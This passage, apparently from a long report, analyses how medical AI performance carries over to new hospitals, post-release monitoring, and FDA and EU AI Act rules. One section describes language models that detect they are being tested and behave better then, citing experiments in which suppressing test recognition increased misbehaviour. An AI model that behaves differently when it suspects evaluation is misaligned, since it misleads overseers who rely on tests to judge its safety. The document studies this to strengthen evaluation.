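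At these rates, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore came from finding additional cancers, some of which might not have caused symptoms within the follow-up period. The trial is still strong evidence that this way of screening detects more cancers without more false alarms.

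Women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening, so the comparison is valid however the software reaches its scores. It also answers the question Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask, because it measures how radiologists perform with the software rather than how the software performs alone. The result may therefore not hold in a clinic whose radiologists use the software differently.

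The trial also shows how slowly such evidence arrives. It recruited women from April 2021 to December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. If the developer has since changed the software, a hospital buying the new version needs a further reason to expect the same performance.

### Why the comparison with drugs is imperfect

Grote objects that test results for AI models carry over to new settings less reliably than results for drugs. If the relevant patient groups are well represented in a drug trial, doctors often assume that the average effect will be similar outside it. But a model's performance can change at another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many photographs unsuitable for it to grade.

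A trial of paracetamol supports a forecast about the next town better than a trial of an X-ray classifier does. Paracetamol acts on physiology, which patients at neighbouring hospitals largely share, whereas the classifier also depends on imaging equipment, file formats and hospital routines. The difference is one of degree, because drugs can also work differently outside a trial, for example in patients who are older or take other medicines. We make this comparison using causal knowledge about what stays the same from place to place, so even the argument for relying on trials depends on some understanding of mechanisms.

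### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis alarm is a well-known case of a model performing worse than its developer's tests suggested. Epic reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the alarm's AUC, based on studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three external validations, with a total cohort of 922,754, and obtained an AUC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), where guessing would give 0.5.

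*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* cites one external validation of Epic's sepsis alarm, which found an AUC of 0.63. The alarm identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A hospital relying on Epic's figures would have expected much better performance.

Even the combined figure is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. The meta-analysis reports a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, so chance accounts for almost none of the variation between results. The confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 describes uncertainty about the average, and individual hospitals can fall well outside it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the alarm have produced AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. Some of this spread may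 come from differences in method, because the alarm makes repeated predictions for each patient and researchers can score every prediction or only the highest one.

The performance of another Epic tool in the same meta-analysis, which predicts unplanned readmissions to hospital, dropped much less. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.73 from one site, and the combined external result was 0.70. A hospital could not have predicted from the developer's figures for the two tools which one's performance would hold up elsewhere.

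Epic has since updated the sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and many alerts were false. The study recommends that each institution test the model on its own patients, which is the safest response to this variation. Testing rather than explanation had also revealed the first version's weakness.

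### Whether accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data

A hospital that cannot test several models on its own patients might choose the one with the best score elsewhere. There is some support for this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on familiar data and on data from a different source. In tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, classifying satellite images and identifying wild animals, models that were more accurate on the familiar data were usually more accurate on the new data too. The relationship was close to a straight line after a standard transformation of the accuracies:

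$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+b$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5. A model with 95% accuracy on the old data would then have about 87% on the new data, and one with 90% would have about 78%. The better model stays ahead, but both do much worse than they did in validation. To forecast accuracy from an old score, the hospital needs *a* and *b*, and estimating them directly requires results from other models tested on labelled data from the new source.

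The linear relationship between performance on old and new data also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that it was weaker on some artificially degraded photographs and on Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue images and are tested on images from a different hospital. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which models that did better on the old data did worse on the new. They argue that earlier studies could have missed this pattern because of which models they compared.

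The invented X-ray classifiers show how such exceptions can arise, since their identical validation scores did not show which one would keep its accuracy. Shortcuts can even reverse the ranking. If a tag agrees with the diagnosis 97% of the time at the first hospital, a model that reads the tag will score higher there than a model that finds lesions with 95% accuracy, but will do much worse wherever the tag is uninformative. A hospital can reasonably use validation scores to choose between candidates when it has nothing better, but evidence that a leading candidate relies on such a tag is a good reason to go against the ranking.

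### Language models that recognise tests

Language models pose a further difficulty because they may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. An X-ray classifier processes a test image exactly as it would process the same image in use, but a language model can pick up signs that a task is artificial, such as an implausible company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. The distributions of test and real inputs then differ in a way that the model can detect and the researchers may overlook.

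Recent language models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. If that suspicion changes how a model behaves, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the statistical bound that those tests support. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers run 300 tests without seeing any misbehaviour, but the model's reasoning mentions a possible test in 95% of them. In the worst case, only the other 15 tests show how the model behaves on tasks it treats as real. Fifteen clean results rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 18%, compared with 1% for all 300. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, or too optimistic, because it may detect a test without mentioning it.

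Research on a model's internals can help determine whether recognising tests affects its behaviour. In the system card published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic described suppressing internal activity associated with recognising a test. In some of these experiments, the model then misbehaved more often, which is evidence that recognition contributed to its good behaviour in testing. The experiments cannot establish how often the model would misbehave in use, because suppressing internal activity may have other effects and the tasks are still artificial. They do give developers a reason to be more cautious about the original test results.

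### Monitoring after release

Hospitals can keep testing a model after they start using it, but they often have to wait for the right answers. In breast screening, some missed cancers come to light only two years later. Testing also requires large samples. A screening programme would need about 530 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, using a conventional test at the 5% significance level. At the cancer rate in the AI group of the Swedish trial, that means screening roughly 66,000 women.

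Monitoring without labels is faster. A hospital can check whether the incoming images have changed, or whether the model is flagging more patients. Both checks can miss changes that matter. They can also raise false alarms, since the images may change in ways that do not affect the model, and an increase in alerts may reflect a real increase in disease.

Mougan and colleagues propose monitoring explanations as well. They compute SHAP scores for validation data and for new, unlabelled data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets of scores apart. If its AUC is about 0.5 on scores it was not trained on, it does no better than chance, and the features are affecting the model's outputs in much the same way as before. A higher AUC indicates an explanation shift. They use a linear classifier, so its coefficients indicate which features' contributions have changed.

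In one of their experiments, a model is trained to predict the product of two numbers. The numbers are unrelated in the original data and have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Each number on its own has the same distribution as before, and standard tests on 50,000 samples found no difference (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60). The same tests on the SHAP scores detected the change, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

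This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because checking one input at a time is a weak alternative. Checking the correlation directly would have easily found the change in samples of that size. Checking the model's average output would have too, since the average product of the two numbers rises from 0 to 0.2.

If the model and the reference data are fixed, a SHAP score depends only on the input. Any shift in the explanations must therefore come from a shift in the inputs, which a sufficiently thorough comparison of the inputs would also detect. Explanations are still useful for singling out the changes that affect the model. If a hospital starts recording patients' phone numbers in a new format and the model ignores phone numbers, the SHAP scores for that input stay at zero and the change triggers no alert. For a model with hundreds of inputs, this could save staff from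 investigating many harmless changes.

An explanation shift does not necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate. In the adding example, the contributions of the two numbers change although the model still gives the right sum. Monitoring for shifts can also miss a failure, because classifier B's explanations stay the same when the tags it reads stop corresponding to the diagnosis. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge earlier theorems showing that a model's deterioration cannot in general be predicted without labels, and they offer their method as a source of hints for engineers. A hospital that receives an alarm can obtain confirmed diagnoses for the affected patients first. It also needs to check a random sample of the other patients, because some failures will not trigger an alarm.

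## How US device regulation weighs transparency and performance

A manufacturer usually has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell diagnostic software to US hospitals. The agency decides mainly on evidence of how well a device performs, and no general rule requires a manufacturer to explain why a trained model gives its outputs. Explanation can change a product's legal status in one case, because software that advises doctors may fall outside device regulation if they can independently review the basis for its advice.

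### What the FDA must find

The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on the device's risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the FDA must find "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under federal regulations (21 CFR 860.7), a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will give clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population".

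Both claims concern future patients. They are much narrower than the claim that a model will be safe wherever people use it, because the manufacturer specifies the intended use and the conditions of use.

The same regulation lets manufacturers submit any evidence they like, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". The term covers well-controlled investigations, weaker kinds of study, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and substantial experience with a device already on sale. It excludes isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions. A heat map for one X-ray looks more like an isolated case report than a controlled investigation. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag could add the tag to 1,000 X-rays and count how often the model changes its answer. The result would be more likely to count as valid scientific evidence, but it would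 be a test of the model's behaviour rather than a post hoc explanation.

Most AI devices reach the market by another route, called 510(k) after a section of the device law. The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, which requires the two to have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA accepts that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a device without AI. A neural network can therefore enter the market by comparison with a program whose rules anyone can read, and the test does not require the network to be equally readable.

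A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take a third route, called De Novo. The FDA then classifies the device type and often sets "special controls", which also bind later devices of the same type. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the FDA has just published final orders classifying two types of analysis software. One analyses images from a camera the patient swallows, and its special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

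A requirement to explain a model could most easily enter the law through special controls. The controls for software that helps doctors read medical images (21 CFR 892.2070) require a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, major components and limitations. They also require test results showing that the software improves readers' performance. They do not require the developer to explain why the trained model calls a particular X-ray abnormal.

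### What the draft guidance asks of performance tests

The FDA's most detailed advice on AI devices is its draft guidance of January 2025. Guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may meet the legal standard in other ways. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027. It was still a draft at the time of that report, 2 October 2026.

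In the draft, the FDA describes how a model may take shortcuts by learning features specific to a scanner or clinic. This can happen if one machine took all the images of diseased patients, or if photographs of melanoma tend to include a ruler. The FDA warns that the error is particularly hard to find when the validation data contain the same pattern. Its main remedy is independent, varied test data. Developers should have no access to these data, which should generally come from sites not used in development. The FDA considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

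This design would expose classifier B, which reads the hospital's tag, if a test site used its tags differently. It would expose classifier C, which fails on unfamiliar scanners, only if a test site had such a scanner. Even then, overall accuracy might barely change, so the FDA also generally asks manufacturers to break results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and imaging equipment.

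The FDA asks for enough patients from a subgroup to give a statistically conclusive result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise it asks for "reasonable numbers". This is a practical compromise, but as with the portable X-rays discussed earlier, getting a few images right doesn't rule out serious failures.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to fix their acceptance criteria and analysis plan before the study begins, and to judge the main results by their 95% confidence intervals. Suppose a manufacturer sets a goal of 85% sensitivity, and its device finds 90 of 100 cancers. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the device has not met the goal. If the device found 360 of 400 cancers, the interval would run from about 87% to 93%, and the device would pass.

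Software that rejects poor images can make a model appear more accurate than it is. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease but reject different numbers of photographs. Suppose, using invented figures, that each app receives 1,000 photographs. The stricter app rejects 200 and gets 760 of the remaining 800 right, or 95%. The more lenient app rejects 50 and gets 860 of the remaining 950 right, or 91%. The FDA recommends a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected image as an error, which would lower the stricter app's score to 76% and the lenient one's to 86%. The worst-case figures would be more useful to a doctor whose patients' photographs are often blurred.

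For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. Babic and colleagues had asked regulators for this kind of evidence. Where the risk justifies it, the FDA also wants manufacturers to test how a model responds to "reasonably foreseeable changes" in its inputs. Explanations could help manufacturers choose which changes to test, but the FDA doesn't ask for this in the draft.

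In the draft, the FDA does ask for a great deal of information about the model itself, including its architecture, features, training methods and any thresholds, in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. But D'Amour and colleagues found that the same code and data can produce models that perform equally well in validation and differently elsewhere. Even a complete description of how the manufacturer made the model therefore doesn't establish how the particular trained model under review will behave on a new scanner.

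### What the FDA means by transparency

US regulators use "transparency" more broadly than the everyday sense of being able to see how a model works, and for most purposes their sense is less demanding. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of guiding principles. They define transparency as how clearly a manufacturer communicates appropriate information about a device to the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand an explanation of that logic. A manufacturer could therefore be transparent about a model whose logic nobody can explain if it communicates the rest clearly.

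The draft guidance applies a similar idea to labelling, which includes instructions and other written material supplied with the device. The FDA recommends that the label cover:

- the sources, sites and size of the development and test data
- performance, with confidence intervals and subgroup results
- compatible equipment and any steps needed to prepare the inputs
- known limitations, such as a rare form of the disease with few examples in the training data
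- the meaning of any visualisation that accompanies the output.

Manufacturers can put much of this in a model card, a short standardised summary, but the FDA does not require one.

This information is often more useful for forecasting than a heat map computed on the manufacturer's images, which doesn't show how a hospital's scanners and patients differ from those in the manufacturer's tests. A hospital can check whether the manufacturer tested its scanner, compare the patients' ages and the frequency of disease with its own, and then adjust its expectations or run a local test.

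The FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk, such as poor performance in some group of patients, may not be enough to control that risk.

The draft mentions explanation tools only briefly. The FDA thinks they can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output, but warns that they could "significantly mislead users" if manufacturers do not design and validate them well for their intended users. By asking manufacturers to test these tools, the FDA treats an explanation as another device feature that needs its own evidence, rather than as evidence that the device works.

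The FDA has good reason to be cautious about confidence. It notes that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, but this is a benefit only if the device performs well. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations made volunteers much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. A manufacturer that validates a heat map should therefore measure whether doctors make better decisions with it, including in cases where the model is wrong.

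### Decision support that doctors can review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. As the FDA (2026) sets out in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its guidance of 29 January, a function has to meet all four parts of the test:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that monitors the body.
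2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

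The first condition excludes image analysis from the exemption, so no X-ray classifier qualifies, however good its heat maps or other explanations are. Software that advises patients or their carers is also outside the exemption, which covers only recommendations to healthcare professionals.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The account should summarise the general approach, which can be machine learning, and give the results of clinical validation studies. It should also describe the data so that doctors can judge whether they represent their own patients. The output should show relevant information about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data.

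Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because a doctor probably won't have time for the review. The FDA also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. National Law Review notes that the 2026 guidance removed most of the earlier language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third condition, but urgency still counts under the fourth. A sepsis alarm such as Epic's would therefore probably remain a device even if it listed the reasons for its alerts.

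The table shows how the FDA's approach applies to several products. All but the X-ray classifier's heat map come from examples in the guidance.

| Software | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a kidney patient's records to treatment guidelines and shows which criteria the patient meets | Not a device | The doctor can check each step against the guidelines |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, from patient records and published evidence | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | It gives a single output, but a doctor reviews it and there is time to do so |
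| Predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Recommends treatment for cognitive impairment after analysing a brain scan | Device | It analyses an image |
| Classifies a chest X-ray and supplies a heat map | Device | It analyses an image |

The second row reflects the FDA's policy on software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA considers a specific diagnostic or treatment output to fail the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

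It is less clear whether a post hoc explanation can satisfy the fourth condition. Suppose a model uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of returning to hospital within a year, and a SHAP chart attributes six percentage points of that risk to age and four to a kidney test. A doctor can check that the kidney result is recent and belongs to the right patient, but can't tell from the chart whether six points is the right amount for the patient's age. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a chart may not even show whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if the kidney result were higher. If the explanation is unfaithful to the model, the doctor is not reviewing the real basis for the recommendation.

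The kidney-guideline software is different because it only applies the guideline's criteria, so a doctor with the patient's records can work through those criteria and reach the recommendation without the software. That is a much stronger independent review than checking whether a list of influential features looks plausible.

Even when a product's legal status depends on whether doctors can review the basis for its recommendations, much of the "basis" that the FDA wants them to review is evidence of performance. The FDA regards a clear understanding of how the software applied its logic to the patient as helpful but does not ask for it in every case, and most of what it recommends concerns data, validation and missing inputs. A SHAP chart would therefore probably not be enough without an account of the data or the validation studies, and a manufacturer with a well-documented statistical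 model might not need one.

A product that meets all four conditions does not need the FDA's permission to go on sale. The doctor's review takes the place of the agency's, so a misleading explanation could do more harm in such a product than in a device the FDA has assessed. The statute also requires only that the software be intended to enable this review, and doctors may not actually carry it out. The FDA says developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the condition. A useful test would include some wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors reject.

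### Planned updates and performance drift

An FDA decision applies to a particular version of a device, but developers often want to retrain a model on new data. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such changes in advance. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the August 2025 version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, described the December guidance as broadening an earlier draft on machine learning to cover AI devices more generally.

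In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, it might plan to retrain an X-ray model on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if its sensitivity stays above a stated level.

The plan is a claim about a model that does not yet exist. An explanation of the current model does little to support that claim, because a retrained model needs a new explanation. Test criteria can carry over from one version to the next, but they need to account for the chance that a version passes by luck. Suppose a manufacturer tests 20 successive versions, each on fresh data, and every version's true sensitivity is exactly the required minimum. If each has a 2.5% chance of appearing to exceed that minimum, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

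A model's performance can also decline without any change to its software. The FDA acknowledges that testing before sale may not fully control the risks, because patients, diseases, equipment and users' behaviour all change. In the draft guidance, it encourages manufacturers to monitor performance, watch for shifts in the inputs and plan a response. But it generally does not require a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices unless the special controls for that type of device include one. It can require monitoring through special controls when it classifies a new type of device, or as a condition of premarket approval for a high-risk device.

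In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures people use, where they get their data, what triggers a closer look, and how they detect and manage drift. The request did not propose new requirements. It suggests that the agency considers the methods unsettled, which is understandable given how long it can take to confirm a diagnosis.

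Generative AI raises similar questions about a wider range of outputs, including text and images. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based". Taylor reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 also include draft guidance on generative AI.

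### How manufacturers tested authorised devices

By February 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices, according to a Reuters count cited by IntuitionLabs. Outsiders learn how such devices were tested mostly from the summaries the FDA publishes after its decisions, and several research teams have found large gaps in those summaries.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, their public summaries reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the evaluation. None of the 54 devices that the researchers classed as high-risk had a prospective study. Ninety-three of the 130 had no publicly reported test at more than one site, and only 17 had a reported evaluation that considered demographic subgroups. Fifty-nine summaries did not give a sample size, and the median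 among the other 71 was 300.

A test on 300 patients can estimate overall accuracy reasonably well, but if it is run at one site, it may include no unfamiliar scanners. Wu and colleagues trained their own models to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from one hospital, and performance fell substantially when they tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals.

Later reviews cover more devices. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, looked for published clinical validation of 521 authorised devices and found none for 226 (43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, read the summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported participants' race or ethnicity, 81.6% did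 not report their ages, and 46.1% gave detailed results of performance studies.

These figures measure disclosure more directly than testing. Public summaries leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the FDA may have seen results for subgroups or additional test sites that the researchers could not. Hospitals still need the missing information to judge whether a test applies to their own patients. The labelling that the draft guidance recommends would fill many of these gaps, but manufacturers do not have to follow a draft.

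Recalls give some indication of what happens after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalled devices often had no reported clinical validation. This is weak evidence that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because a recall can result from an ordinary software fault, and widely sold devices give users more chances to notice faults.

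## How European law weighs transparency and performance

A manufacturer that sells diagnostic AI in the European Union must comply with two main laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 already requires clinical evidence that a device works. The AI Act of 2024 will add duties specific to AI, including making a system transparent enough for hospitals to interpret its output. US device law has no general rule that requires this much transparency. But both European laws rely on testing for evidence of how a system will perform, as the FDA does.

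In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the Act now reads. The Act uses "provider" for a company that develops and sells an AI system and "deployer" for an organisation that uses one, such as a hospital.

### Which medical systems the Act covers, and from when

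The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (a committee of national representatives) classes a medical AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it (MDCG 2025-6). Notified bodies are independent organisations that check products before sale. The MDR requires their assessment for every device in risk class IIa or above, so an X-ray classifier sold to hospitals would normally be high-risk.

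A classifier that a hospital builds and uses only in-house does not count as high-risk under these rules if the hospital meets certain conditions in the MDR. It could still rely on a shortcut or fail on a new scanner. The MDCG plans further guidance for such systems because of their possible risks.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Stand-alone systems are those with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and migration. Diagnostic software sold without hardware is still a regulated product, so the duties apply to it from 2 August 2028, a year later than the date in MDCG's guidance.

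Some products will remain exempt after that date. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before then can keep selling others until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy an AI device in 2030 that has never had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although the MDR would still apply. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to delay major improvements, because a significant change would end it.

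### The duties compared

Only one of the Act's main duties for high-risk systems is entirely about past decisions, and it does not cover most diagnostic devices.

| Duty | Past outputs or future behaviour | Whether a post hoc explanation could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (Article 9) | Future behaviour | No, but it could suggest what to test |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Both | Only a small part |
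| Transparency (Article 13) | Both: how to interpret an output and what accuracy to expect | Possibly the part about interpreting outputs |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Each output as it appears, and the system's limitations | Partly, if it helps people recognise errors |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Future behaviour | No |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Future behaviour, judged from existing evidence | No |
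| Monitoring (Article 72) | Performance in use, to detect problems and prevent further ones | No, but it could provide a warning |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Past decisions | Partly |

### Tests against criteria set in advance

Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. Before sale, they must test the system against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Providers define these themselves. The Act does not set the thresholds or specify how confident a provider must be that a system meets them.

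That choice can greatly affect whether software that falls short passes the test. Suppose a provider wants its software to detect at least 85% of cancers, but the true figure is 82%. If the provider tests it on 100 cancers and accepts any result of 85 or more, the software has about a 26% chance of passing. If the provider instead requires 95% confidence that the true figure is above 85%, the software must detect at least 92 of the 100, and its chance of passing is below 1%. Only the second rule is a severe test, although both use a probabilistic threshold set in advance.

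Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. A provider that trained and tested an X-ray classifier on one type of scanner would therefore find it hard to justify selling it for use with all types. This is one of the Act's most direct protections against distribution shift, although its effect depends on what notified bodies accept as sufficiently representative.

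In the Act, "validation data" means data that developers use to evaluate and tune a model, and "testing data" means data for the independent check before sale. Under the MDR, validation means showing that a device is fit for its intended use, which is closer to the FDA's meaning. Documents for a single European product may therefore use "validation" in both senses.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in themselves or their environment. These could include images from an unfamiliar scanner, but the article does not mention distribution shift. It gives backup and fail-safe plans as examples of how to achieve robustness, which would not help with classifier C unless something first detected that the image was unfamiliar.

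A post hoc explanation cannot show that a system meets an accuracy threshold, but it can help reveal a risk that the provider must address. If a heat map and a follow-up experiment show that a model relies on hospital tags, Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce that risk as far as technically feasible through design and development. A heat map that reveals nothing suspicious does not relieve the provider of any duty to test.

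### What Article 13 requires

Under Article 13, a high-risk system has to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that give, among other things:

- the accuracy measured in tests and the accuracy that deployers can expect
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate
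- relevant information about the training, validation and test data, when appropriate
- the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, where applicable.

Most of this list concerns performance. The provider must state an expected accuracy and the circumstances that may change it, which amounts to publishing a forecast. If tests show that a model does worse on one brand of scanner, the instructions must include this. The duty is less useful for shortcuts nobody suspects, because a failure the provider has never looked for may be neither known nor foreseeable.

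Legal scholars disagree about whether Article 13 also requires explainability. In *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2022) interpreted the original proposal as setting minimum requirements for explaining high-risk systems, and looked for ways to measure whether explanations met them. In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) concluded that the proposal neither required explainable-AI techniques nor banned black boxes, and that it dealt with opaque systems through documentation, transparency and human oversight. The article's central sentence changed little between the proposal and the final Act, so the disagreement is still relevant.

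The AI Act's preamble gives the broader reading some support. Recital 72 presents transparency as a response to the opacity and complexity of some AI systems, and says that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. MDCG goes further and describes explainability as a binding obligation. It says manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of a device's AI components. However, a recital helps courts interpret the law and does not create a duty by itself. MDCG's guidance is not binding either, as it acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

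The narrower reading fits the wording of Article 13 better. The article requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, and a system's instructions have to cover its ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". That qualification would be unnecessary if every high-risk system needed this ability. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring providers to use all available technical means to make outputs interpretable, but the final Act omits this requirement.

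People can also interpret an output without knowing how the model produced it. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk score of 0.8 and, according to the instructions, about 80% of test patients with that score had the disease. A doctor then knows what the score means, even if nobody can explain how the model calculated it. The doctor still needs to know whether this holds at their own hospital, because a score of 0.8 could mean a much lower risk where the disease is rarer.

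The meaning of "sufficiently transparent" may change over time. Under Article 8, providers must comply with the requirements in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a regulator could expect more as explanation methods improve. A court that adopted the broader reading would require providers to help hospitals understand their systems, but it would still not accept an explanation in place of the tests that Articles 9 and 15 require.

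### Oversight by doctors and explanations for patients

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions available "interpretation tools and methods" as something to take into account, so a heat map is more likely to help with compliance for this duty than for any other.

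The same article requires providers to help users stay aware of automation bias. Heat maps can make this duty harder to meet, because they sometimes lead people to accept a model's errors.

For AI systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act relies on human verification rather than explanations. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must each verify it separately, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and migration. These checks are useful even if nobody knows why the system produced the match. A second reader can serve a similar purpose in radiology.

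Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes software that prioritises emergency patients, but not ordinary diagnostic software.

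A SHAP chart could form part of the explanation, but a deployer might not need one. A public agency could explain that an official used a risk score along with an applicant's income and medical records, and describe how each affected the decision. If the agency does include a SHAP chart, the applicant shouldn't take it as advice on how to get a different result next time, because SHAP scores may not show how the output would change if one feature changed.

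The right will probably have little effect before December 2027, since it depends on the classification rules that the Omnibus postponed.

### Documentation and conformity assessment

Article 11 requires providers to compile technical documentation before sale. Annex IV lists its contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise, and the data the developers used. Providers must also supply their testing procedures, dated and signed test reports, expected accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. An explanation method can appear in the account of how deployers will interpret the outputs, but it meets only a small part of what the annex requires.

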